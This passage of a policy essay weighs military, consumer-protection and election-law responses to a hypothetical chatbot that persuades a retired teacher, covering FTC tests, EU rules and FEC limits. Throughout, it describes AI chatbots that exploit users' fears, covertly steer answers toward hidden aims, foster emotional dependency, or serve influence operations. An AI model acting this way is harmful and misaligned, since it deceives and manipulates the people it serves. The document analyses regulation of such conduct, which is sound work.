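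Under the data-centred definition, the Chinese state's breaches of the Office of Personnel Management, Equifax, Anthem and Marriott count as preparations for persuasion, as does collecting encrypted messages that an adversary hopes to decode later with a quantum computer. Green also includes a robot-toy maker whose app let a third party in China collect children's locations, because a profile of a fourteen-year-old may one day be useful against a defence engineer. Most of the defences he recommends already exist in civilian agencies, and he wants the Pentagon to use their information without taking them over.

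He is open about wanting the military label to help data defence get funding. Data defence, he writes, "does not resemble a weapon until the definition connects it to a fight", and he thinks this partly explains its lack of money. This is securitisation in Wæver's sense, though unusually, most of the benefits would go to civilian regulators.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, it treats precise targeting as the source of the danger, yet Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* cites research suggesting that much advertising money is wasted even with precise digital targeting. Second, restrictions on bulk data transfers would do little for the teacher, who told the chatbot about her bank herself. A message-centred definition would fit her case better in one respect, because it would focus on what the chatbot said to her, but it would give the case to specialists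 whom the law keeps away from American audiences.

### What the law permits abroad and forbids at home

Section 1631 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 is the clearest statement of the Pentagon's powers. Congress affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct military operations, including clandestine ones, in the "information environment" to defend the United States, its allies and its interests, and to respond to a foreign power's malicious influence activities against Americans. The section covers operations short of hostilities and in places without active fighting, for purposes that include influence and deterrence. It does not authorise any particular operation.

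The category also determines which oversight rules apply. American law defines a covert action as an activity meant to influence conditions abroad while concealing the US government's role. The president must approve each one in a written finding, and the administration must report it to the congressional intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt from those rules, and section 1631 counts clandestine military operations in the information environment as such activities. A CIA officer who wants to run fake personas abroad therefore needs a presidential finding, while a military commander needs approval through the chain of command. The Pentagon briefs the armed services committees on the military operations every quarter.

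Chenoweth told The Cipher Brief that he seldom finds a lack of legal authority. The usual obstacle, he said, is getting a superior's permission to use the authority an organisation already has. This means the military can usually respond without a new law from Congress, and an administration can expand such operations a good deal without a public debate.

Several separate rules keep this work away from audiences in the United States:

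- The covert-action statute forbids covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media".
- Section 2241a of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, bars the Pentagon from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless another law specifically authorises it.
- Military doctrine defines psychological operations, now officially called military information support operations, as aimed at foreign audiences.
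- Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's procedures under it restrict intelligence collection about Americans.

The domestic restrictions in the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 apply to the State Department and the government's international broadcasters, not to the Pentagon, although people often add the act to this list.

The covert-action rule depends on intent. An English-language persona built to influence readers in Manila can also reach readers in Minneapolis, and the rule does not clearly forbid that if nobody meant it to. The rules also do not stop the military from protecting Americans by acting against people abroad. During the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, cut off internet access at Russia's Internet Research Agency, according to the *Washington Post*, an operation no civilian regulator could have carried out.

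If the foreign state's chatbot ran on servers overseas, the National Security Agency (NSA) could collect intelligence on its operators and Cyber Command might disrupt it. Neither would normally contact the teacher or try to correct what she had come to believe, so somebody else would have to tell her or the company whose model she was using.

### Measuring changed behaviour

Chenoweth measures success by whether a chosen audience changes its behaviour. Planners decide what they want to happen, identify the people who can make it happen, and check whether those people do it. One of his examples is a counter-terrorism target who tends to go to a particular café. If an operation persuades him to go to a different one, where an arrest would be safer, the planners can see that it has worked.

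He rejects the common complaint that influence is too hard to measure, and blames small budgets instead. Pouring a bucket of water into the Potomac adds water, he said, but no sensor will detect it. Planners therefore need a bigger effect or a better sensor. The Irregular Warfare Initiative is more sceptical, because psychological operations often lack both clear metrics and access to data on how an adversary behaves. It recommends a full review of the past 25 years of influence operations before anyone invests in a new concept. The effect is easy to measure in the café example, which involves one man and one visible act. It is harder to measure when an operation aims to reduce a population's trust in its government, because millions of people are involved and many of them had other reasons to lose trust.

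Defenders know less than attackers. The people running an operation know whom they are trying to influence, what they want from those people and when the operation began. Defenders have to discover all of this and then work out what would have happened without the operation. If the teacher later votes for a candidate who opposes the alliance, the cause may be the chatbot, the failure of her bank or a long-held dislike of the alliance. Collecting enough information about Americans' earlier beliefs to separate such causes would come close to what the domestic restrictions exist to prevent.

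The measure works better for defending the armed forces themselves. Instructors can feed a headquarters false reports during an exercise and see how quickly its staff recover, which is a reasonable test of the resilience NATO's scientists want. There is no equivalent exercise for an electorate, and no agreed correct decision to judge voters' choices against.

### The offices that closed

The military is not allowed to work on American audiences, so its usefulness in defence depends on civilian partners who can. In 2025 the Trump administration closed or reduced three of the main offices that had tracked foreign influence.

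In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated covert foreign campaigns inside the United States and shared information with technology companies. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation. That office had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, whose authority Congress let lapse in December 2024. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a plan to cut her office by more than 40% and move the remaining core functions of its Foreign Malign Influence Center elsewhere in the organisation. The centre had coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments of foreign influence.

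The administration gave related reasons for all three decisions. Bondi wanted to free resources and end what she called the risk of "weaponization". Rubio said the State Department's office had worked to silence Americans. Gabbard called the influence centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech. The complaint had some factual basis. FBI officials had discussed posts with social-media companies, and conservative publishers had sued over the Global Engagement Center's support for organisations that rated American news sites. But it is a less persuasive reason to weaken a centre that mostly wrote and coordinated intelligence assessments, because the administration could have banned contact with platforms and kept the analysts.

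Critics also point out that the administration was dismantling some of its own earlier work. CNN (2026) reported that several of the offices and procedures facing cuts, including a dedicated FBI team, dated from Trump's first term. Trump had also dismissed General Tim Haugh, who headed Cyber Command and the NSA and had led operations against Russian meddling. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CNN that the country was entering the 2026 elections "with our guard down".

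For part of 2026 even the military's role was unclear. Cyber Command and the NSA had run a joint election security group in earlier elections, but their new chief testified that he did not know whether it would return. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats* reported some weeks later that the two organisations were expected to reconvene the group, and that the intelligence director's office had named officials to coordinate the response to election threats. In a CNN story carried by KEYT, the NSA confirmed only that it had appointed an "Election lead".

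### The September 2026 order

In a memo dated 22 September, Hegseth directed the military to help counter foreign interference in U.S. elections. Caputo and Gibson (2026), in *Hegseth directs Defense Dept. to fight foreigners who "meddle" in U.S. elections*, describe the memo's three instructions. Cyber Command and the Pentagon's combat support agencies, which include the NSA, were to prioritise stopping foreign interference. Defence intelligence organisations were to collect and produce information on foreign threats to the elections, within the law. Cyber Command was also to work with the Department of Homeland Security against foreign cyber threats. Officials said the effort would use their most advanced AI capabilities to date.

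The government's explanation of the order combined two different tasks. In the department's statement, reposted as *Hegseth Signs Directive to Defend 2026 Elections From Foreign Threats* (2026), spokesman Sean Parnell promised to defend voting systems and to "expose foreign malign influence". General Joshua Rudd, the new head of Cyber Command and the NSA, spoke only of cyber threats and "malicious foreign cyber actors". Hegseth said he aimed to protect the "reliability of America's voting mechanisms". Given that aim, the order fits an attack on a registration database much better than a chatbot that weakens support for an alliance without mentioning the election.

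The order was less of a departure than its language might suggest. ABC News' *Hegseth directs military cyber forces to use 'every authorized asset'* (2026) called it routine, and the Biden administration had given Cyber Command and the NSA a similar task before the 2022 midterms. The main change was in the rest of the government, which had dismantled or reorganised offices that tracked foreign influence and reduced civilian support for election security, including CISA's, according to *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Cyber Command can stop an operator abroad, but it has fewer partners at home to report what the operator is doing to Americans.

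Other critics worry that a mission against foreigners could be used domestically. The order does not send troops to polling places, but Caputo and Gibson note that Trump had refused to rule this out. They also recall a memo his allies circulated after the 2020 election that asked him to search the NSA's raw intercepted data for election fraud. The officials named in it denied having seen it at the time, and the 2026 order does not repeat the request.

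The objection is still right about a weakness in the trigger. Hegseth's staff drafted the order partly in response to a July speech in which Trump accused China of interfering in the 2020 election, which China denied. The public usually cannot inspect the intelligence behind such an accusation. A government that controls both the evidence and the military response could describe a domestic dispute as a foreign attack, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong before the vote.

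### Permission to persuade

A government that treats persuasion as warfare gives its own forces a reason to practise it. Most of Chenoweth's examples describe this kind of use. Besides the man in the café, he described finding a military-age man whose favourite colour is red and who loves the television show *Magnum, P.I.*, and then writing messages that would move him "in a particular direction". GoLaxy's critics accuse the company of offering the same thing for use on different targets.

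The US military has already run a campaign that shows the danger. In 2024 a Reuters investigation found that it had used fake accounts during the Covid-19 pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine, first in the Philippines and later in Central Asia and the Middle East. Some messages told Muslims that the vaccine contained pork. The Pentagon defended its work as a response to Chinese propaganda blaming the United States for the virus. Nobody has established how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign, so both the harm it did and its success by Chenoweth's own measure are unknown.

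That campaign relied on people writing posts. In August 2025 *The Intercept* published details of a document in which Special Operations Command sought AI agents that could increase the scale of influence operations, respond to events in real time and "suppress dissenting arguments" among foreign audiences. The document does not prove that the command has used such agents. But their methods would be hard to distinguish from those of a foreign chatbot that the same command might have to stop.

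Defenders of such programmes can reply that an open society has to compete with rivals who already use these tools, and that American law bars their use on Americans. Chenoweth said that government does not try to influence American audiences, "or shouldn't". But those limits depend on where people live and who they are, not on whether the persuasion is honest. If the retired teacher lived in Manila, the rules that stop the Pentagon from sending her propaganda in the United States would not protect her from a similar US military chatbot.

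## The case for treating it as a consumer-protection problem

Unlike the limits on military persuasion, consumer-protection law requires businesses to treat their customers fairly, and it applies to foreign and domestic sellers alike. In the United States, the FTC enforces the main federal law, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In the EU, national consumer authorities apply a common directive. Of the four operators who might rent the chatbot, these agencies would deal with the advertiser and the fraudster, who pretends to be a legitimate business.

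### A named company and a customer

A consumer agency often doesn't have to trace who is behind a chatbot, because sellers have to tell buyers where to send the money. The coin dealer has a name, a bank account and terms of service. The FTC can demand the chatbot's hidden instructions, its notes on the teacher and any tests of which arguments sold the most coins. Investigators of the foreign state's chatbot couldn't count on getting such records.

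Businesses also have a lasting motive to manipulate people. According to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank EPC, chatbots often start intimate relationships with people who only wanted an assistant, and use emotional tricks to keep them engaged. Companies that depend on advertising or data sales profit from the extra time people spend with the chatbots.

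The law needs no amendment to cover such companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever technology the seller uses. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy think tank, agreed in comments to the FTC that AI has no exemption, and cited earlier cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over what they claimed their AI could do. A case about what a chatbot told a customer would go only slightly further if the chatbot was selling something, since a seller is normally responsible for its own sales pitch.

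### Deception and the coin dealer

The FTC's test for deception has three elements, which ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, sets out in its own comments to the agency:

- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
- The FTC must judge it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the group the seller was addressing.
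- It must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do about the product.

Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, points out that the FTC doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived. The FTC therefore avoids the hardest problem facing the military and cybersecurity agencies, which is proving that a message changed somebody's mind.

Suppose the dealer's chatbot introduces itself as a free savings adviser and tells the teacher that gold is safer than a bank deposit. The FTC would have a strong case. The claim is misleading because federal insurance covers deposits up to $250,000 at each bank, while the price of gold can fall sharply. The chatbot also doesn't disclose that a coin dealer pays for its advice. If the dealer targeted people hurt by bank failures, the FTC could consider how a reasonable person in that position would understand the conversation. The claim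 is material because safety is the teacher's main reason for buying, and she would probably trust the advice less if she knew who was paying for it.

Now suppose the chatbot names the dealer at the start of every conversation and makes only true statements. It tells her that banks do fail, that hers did, and that a coin in a drawer has no issuer that can go bankrupt. Whenever she hesitates, it mentions the savings she lost. The FTC could argue that these statements mislead her unless the chatbot also says that the coin's price could fall. If the chatbot did say so, the deception case would largely disappear, even though the dealer would still be using her fear to sell to her.

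### Unfairness, which does not require a lie

The FTC could then argue that the practice is unfair. It would have to prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The first element is easy to meet if the teacher overpays for coins. Even a small loss can count as substantial when many people suffer it. The teacher's anxiety probably wouldn't count, because emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness.

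The second would probably decide the case. The dealer would argue that the teacher could have closed the chat or compared prices elsewhere. The FTC could answer that she couldn't guard against the chatbot's technique because she didn't know it was keeping notes on her fears and trying out arguments. The 1980 statement gives this answer some support, since its examples of practices that prevent free choice include undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling sham cures to cancer patients. But a retired teacher in good health is a much less obvious example.

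On the third element, the dealer would argue that the same notes help the chatbot answer her questions and that many buyers are happy with their coins. The FTC would do best to single out one instruction, such as mentioning her lost savings whenever she hesitates, and show that buyers would lose nothing without it.

Unfairness can in principle cover manipulation that uses only true statements, but the FTC has to prove more than it would for deception. An agency with limited staff will tend to look for a false claim, even when its main concern is the manipulation.

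### Rytr and the maker of the tool

The dealer rented the chatbot from another company, and the FTC has changed its position on how far the maker of such a tool is responsible for what its customers do. In September 2024 it brought a complaint against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. A subscriber could enter a few words and get a detailed review with specifics the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC alleged that Rytr was giving subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and that offering the feature was also unfair. A final order that December barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

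Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following month. They objected that the tool had lawful uses and that the complaint didn't allege that any subscriber had posted a false review. In December 2025 the FTC, under Ferguson, reopened the case and set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

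The dissenters had a reasonable point about proof, since a tool that writes a draft has not yet deceived anyone. But a supplier that makes persuasion cheap for thousands of sellers may do more to spread it than any one of them. After the reversal, the FTC could still pursue the coin dealer but was less likely to pursue the company that supplied the dealer's chatbot merely because customers might misuse it. As at CISA, the people in charge and the president's policy had changed while the law stayed the same.

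### The 2026 draft on steering AI outputs

Six months after dropping the Rytr order, the FTC proposed a theory that could cover much more of what chatbots tell people. The commissioners approved a nine-page draft 2–0 on 1 July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that an AI company may violate Section 5 if it steers a system's output "contrary to consumers’ reasonable expectations".

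The consumer-protection argument starts with AI companies' own marketing, which the FTC quotes as evidence that they promise the best answers their systems can give (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), if a company markets a system as accurate or objective, users can reasonably expect its answers to be as good as its technical limits allow. Under this theory, which does not target unintentional errors by the model, a company that secretly directs the system towards some other goal, ideological or otherwise, may be deceiving users. The company can protect itself by disclosing the goal, but only if the disclosure is prominent and strong enough to correct the impression left by its marketing.

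This theory matters for persuasion because it can apply even when the conversation isn't commercial. Suppose a company sells the teacher a subscription to an "objective" assistant and secretly instructs it to weaken her support for an alliance. The assistant sells her nothing during the conversation and mentions no candidate. But the company made a false promise about the assistant when it sold her the subscription, and on the FTC's theory that could be enough. The theory wouldn't apply to a company that advertised its assistant as opposed to the alliance, however manipulative the assistant was.

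The FTC's purpose was narrower. In Executive Order 14365, President Trump directed it to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs to satisfy state laws (Inside Privacy, 2026). In the draft, the FTC singles out Colorado's revised AI law, which it thinks could push companies to suppress accurate answers. The FTC argues that complying with a state law doesn't excuse deceiving users, and that federal law may override conflicting state laws.

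ICLE supports parts of the draft, including its call for a single national AI policy and its view that most AI providers are subject to the FTC Act. But it wants substantial revisions, because the draft gives few examples of what would be illegal and because ICLE doubts that state AI laws make it impossible to obey the FTC Act as well. ICLE also questions whether the companies have promised what the FTC thinks they have. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic's terms tell them to check outputs independently. These warnings are a good answer to a complaint about errors but a poor one to a complaint about steering, since a user who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes still doesn't know that somebody has given it a hidden aim.

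Other groups want the FTC to abandon the draft. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the agency of wrongly assuming that correcting a system's biases makes it less accurate. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked for its withdrawal. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) raises constitutional objections and argues that the draft exceeds the FTC's powers under Section 5 and is vague enough to let officials put improper pressure on AI companies. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC has misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. This objection may be the most serious practical one, because developers shape every commercial model by choosing which answers to reward in training, so there is no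 unsteered version for comparison. The theory works best where investigators find a specific secret instruction, as they would in the teacher's case.

The statement is not final. The FTC stopped taking comments on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists processing the responses as the latest step. Adopting the statement would not create a new offence. As the law firm BCLP (2026) notes, a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, and the FTC would still have to prove each element of deception in every case.

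### Companion chatbots

Consumer law is harder to apply to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, because a user may be harmed without receiving any sales pitch. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test such products for harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement and handle the contents of conversations. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, a valuable power when the evidence is in private chats.

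A 6(b) inquiry is a study, however, and does not by itself punish a company or change a product. It usually results in a report, and the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. An earlier 6(b) study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

Some states have moved faster. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar safety procedure, and operators must disclose that the chatbot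 is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on an agency.

These laws mostly address self-harm and users mistaking a chatbot for a person. The teacher already knows she is talking to a machine, and a reminder every three hours wouldn't reveal what it was steering her to believe. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewards designed to increase engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots comes closer to regulating persuasion. A supplier must label any advertisement in a conversation, and may not use what the user has typed to choose which outside product to advertise or how to present it. This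 would prohibit the coin dealer's whole method, but only if the chatbot offered mental-health support, not if it posed as a savings adviser.

The European Commission proposed a broader rule for children on 17 September 2026, in the EU KIDS Act. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains that providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse what a minor had told the chatbot in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. This would remove the record of beliefs and fears that the imaginary chatbot depends on. Limiting memory would also make companions less useful, and providers would struggle to say when attachment becomes dependency. As Roeingh observes, no single message in such a relationship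 has to be harmful. Because the proposal is meant for children, it would not protect a retired teacher.

### The European test and its proposed replacement

The EU's main consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Misleading and aggressive practices are unfair, and a blacklist names some that are unfair in all circumstances.

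The directive handles the truthful coin dealer better than American law does. One sign of an aggressive practice is that the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The teacher's loss of her savings might qualify, and an authority would not need to find that the dealer said anything false. The authority would still have to show that the pressure significantly impaired her freedom of choice and was likely to change her decision about the coins.

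On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the directive's substance and add new rules for digital markets. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give first reactions from German researchers in *Digitalregeln*. Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law, calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fills gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, which itself bans some forms of manipulation.

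No single article deals with chatbot persuasion. The relevant duties are spread over several, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describe in detail:

| Article | What the proposal would require | Effect on the coin dealer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Traders may not design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour | Could cover the use of her fear, if courts treat what a chatbot says as part of its interface |
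| 12 | Traders may not target advertisements by profiling people they know, with reasonable certainty, to be minors, or by using sensitive data such as health or political opinions | The dealer could not use her politics to target her, but could use the loss of her savings |
| 17 | Users must be able to switch off certain features that encourage compulsive or excessive use | She might be able to turn off a friendly persona |
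| 26 | Consumers choose how far an AI agent may make contracts for them, and the agent must disclose any payment or conflict of interest and get their consent to the contract | Applies only if the chatbot can make the purchase for her |

The strictest disclosure rule therefore applies to software that buys things. Under Article 26, an agent whose provider receives a commission must disclose the commission and wait for the consumer's approval, even if she has told the agent to act alone. The rule does not cover a chatbot that persuades her to place the order herself, although hiding the chatbot's commercial purpose would still be a misleading omission under the rules carried over from 2005. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would offer little protection against a chatbot recommending an investment account.

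Article 12 is narrower than the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits this ban. The revised definition of a vulnerable consumer may help a little. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair judgement, so someone who is merely tired or worried about money may not qualify.

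Critics have faulted Article 17 as both too weak and too broad. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on press leaks of the draft, describes the provision as covering AI systems that simulate relationships to keep people using them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the digital-rights network EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission had considered disabling such features by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) argues that "addictive design" is a made-up category without clinical evidence, and that the definition could apply equally to books and television.

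Excessive app use can be a real problem even without a medical diagnosis, because people can still regret the hours they spent. But "excessive" has no obvious threshold, and regulators will have to choose one. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. If the term survives the negotiations, officials will have a new legal category for some of what chatbots do.

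National authorities would still enforce the rules, but the Commission could investigate and punish certain widespread infringements itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to negotiate the proposal, and the German government had already objected in October to replacing the 2005 directive. That directive remains the law until the new rules apply, which would be 12 months after the final text enters into force. Under the timetable Busch and colleagues cite, they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

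### Money, refunds and distorted decisions

Consumer agencies mostly measure harm in money. Americans reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including $5.7 billion to investment scams of the kind the teacher's fraudster runs. In the EU, the Commission's 2024 review estimated that harmful online practices cost at least €7.9 billion a year, according to EPC. The Digital Fairness Act's estimated benefit is €13.7 billion a year, including the value of people's lost time. Eastmoney reports that the recurring costs to businesses would be €678 million.

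Measuring harm in money lets an agency compare schemes, and it can sometimes return the money. Neither CISA nor Cyber Command can offer the teacher anything comparable. Refunds have become harder to obtain in the United States, though. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its preferred legal route to recover consumers' money, and the remaining routes are slower or narrower. A low refund total may therefore reflect the agency's limited powers as much as it reflects little harm.

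The loss figures also depend on victims realising what happened. The teacher will probably report the fraudster once her money is gone, but she is unlikely to report a dealer whose coins she is glad to own. Manipulation that works well may leave people satisfied. European authorities avoid some of this difficulty by considering whether a practice was likely to distort a typical consumer's decision, so they don't have to wait for complaints. The decision must still be of a kind the law covers.

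When the dealer's chatbot stops selling coins and argues that gold should be tax-free, there may be no transactional decision. The new European text would help a little, because it explicitly counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. If a chatbot uses manipulative tricks to keep the teacher talking for three hours, an authority could treat those hours as a loss and even put a price on them, but it would have no way to value the opinion she formed in that time. In a related criticism, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, argues that existing rules deal with improper influence on particular consumption choices but miss the commercial incentives that produce it.

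Some of the harm may not fall on the customer. If a popular assistant makes a million users slightly less supportive of an alliance, none of them has lost anything a court could refund, and the consequences also reach people who never used the assistant. EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* argues that regulation of such systems must go beyond data protection and consumer rights because democracy is also at stake.

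Regulators have occasionally used consumer law to correct a false belief. In the 1970s the FTC found that decades of advertising had convinced Americans that Listerine mouthwash prevented colds, and that many would go on believing it after the advertisements stopped. It ordered the manufacturer to state in its next $10 million of advertising that Listerine did not prevent colds or sore throats, and a federal appeals court upheld most of the order in 1977. The remedy suited consumer protection because the belief was about a product and laboratory tests could show that it was false. It would not suit the teacher's opinion of an alliance, which meets neither condition.

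## The case for treating it as an election problem

Consumer agencies cannot put a monetary value on a changed political opinion, but election officials don't have to. For more than a century, legislators have regulated attempts to win votes, mostly through rules on who may spend money, what they must disclose and when. In the United States, the FEC enforces federal campaign finance rules, while states and counties run the elections. In the EU, national authorities share the work with the European Commission. Of the four operators who might rent the chatbot, the political campaign fits this category best, and the foreign state would also fit if it tried to influence a vote.

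### Why votes get special treatment

A voter who regrets a vote cannot undo it the way a customer can resell a gold coin or sue the dealer. The voter has to wait for the next election, and by then the winner may have appointed judges who will serve for decades. Because ballots are secret, nobody can identify and subtract the votes that a deceptive chatbot won. A court can order a new election, but that also throws out the votes of millions of people who were not deceived. Romania's constitutional court did this in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a covert social-media campaign for one candidate.

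Deception just before polling day is especially hard to correct. The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, in its *Tracker* of state legislation, warns that a deepfake (a fake image, recording or video made with AI) could appear hours before an election, with no time to debunk it. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that a deepfake during Ireland's 2025 presidential election showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and announcing that the vote was off. Connolly won, but a correction the day after the vote would have come too late for any supporter who had stayed at home.

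Election law also has a practical advantage, because much of it works without anyone judging whether a political argument is true. US federal law limits donations to candidates, bars foreign nationals from spending on elections and requires campaigns to name their larger donors. Some duties become stricter as the vote approaches. For example, anyone who independently spends $1,000 or more urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate in the last 20 days before the election must report it within 24 hours. If a campaign hid its payments for the teacher's chatbot, the FEC could pursue the campaign for the concealment alone.

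### What the FEC can do about deception

In July 2023 Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign advertisements. More than 2,000 people and organisations commented. In September 2024 the commissioners declined to write a new regulation and issued an interpretive rule instead. The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) explains that the ban is "technology neutral", so it applies to fraud committed with AI just as it does to fraud committed with a forged signature. *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, by two Democratic commissioners, called this an important bipartisan step. But the rule binds neither the FEC nor the public, and it left the ban as narrow as before.

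The ban prohibits two kinds of impersonation. A federal candidate, or someone working for one, may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. Nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, by the FEC's Republican chairman at the time, gives an example from a 2000 congressional race in California. A Republican campaign sent a letter criticising its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, and admitted its real source only in tiny print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law. But a candidate who invents a statement by an opponent generally doesn't break the ban, as long as a proper disclaimer identifies who is responsible for the advertisement.

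Applied to the teacher's chatbot, the ban would produce these results:

| What the chatbot does | Operator | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to speak for the opposing candidate and says that candidate will cut her pension | A candidate's campaign | Probably, because the campaign is impersonating its opponent to cost the opponent votes |
| Makes the same claim | An outside group | No, unless the chatbot also asks for money |
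| Claims to represent a party and asks for a donation | A fraudster | Yes |
| Invents a statement by the opponent | A candidate's campaign, under its own name | No |
| Uses true facts to exploit her fear of another bank failure | Any of them, under its own name | No |

Cooksey argued that the FEC could enforce only the law Congress had written, and that inventing an opponent's words is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. He is probably right about the law. He also thought worries about AI in campaigns were still mostly theoretical, a view that was easier to defend in 2024 than after the 2026 campaigns. As evidence that the FEC lacked the authority, he pointed to bills in Congress that would have granted it. But those bills also dealt with fakes. One covered imitations of a candidate's voice and another covered deceptive "audio or visual media", so neither would have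 applied to typed conversations.

The FEC's disclosure rules come closer to covering the chatbot. A political committee must put a disclaimer on its public website, on ads it pays to place on other people's sites and apps, and on emails when it sends more than 500 that are substantially similar. If the campaign runs the chatbot on its own website, the site must name the campaign. If it pays a companion-chatbot company to work its message into conversations, the message looks like a paid placement and probably needs a disclaimer too. But the rules do not specify whether the chatbot must identify its sponsor during the conversation, and a system that writes each email for its individual reader may never send more than 500 similar ones. An outside group that isn't a registered political committee may not need a disclaimer if it runs the chatbot on its own site.

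### Nineteen months without a quorum

Throughout the 2026 general-election campaign, the FEC could not have punished even a clear violation. By law it has six seats and needs four members to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that the commission was down to two members. Its staff still published campaigns' financial reports and queried excessive donations.

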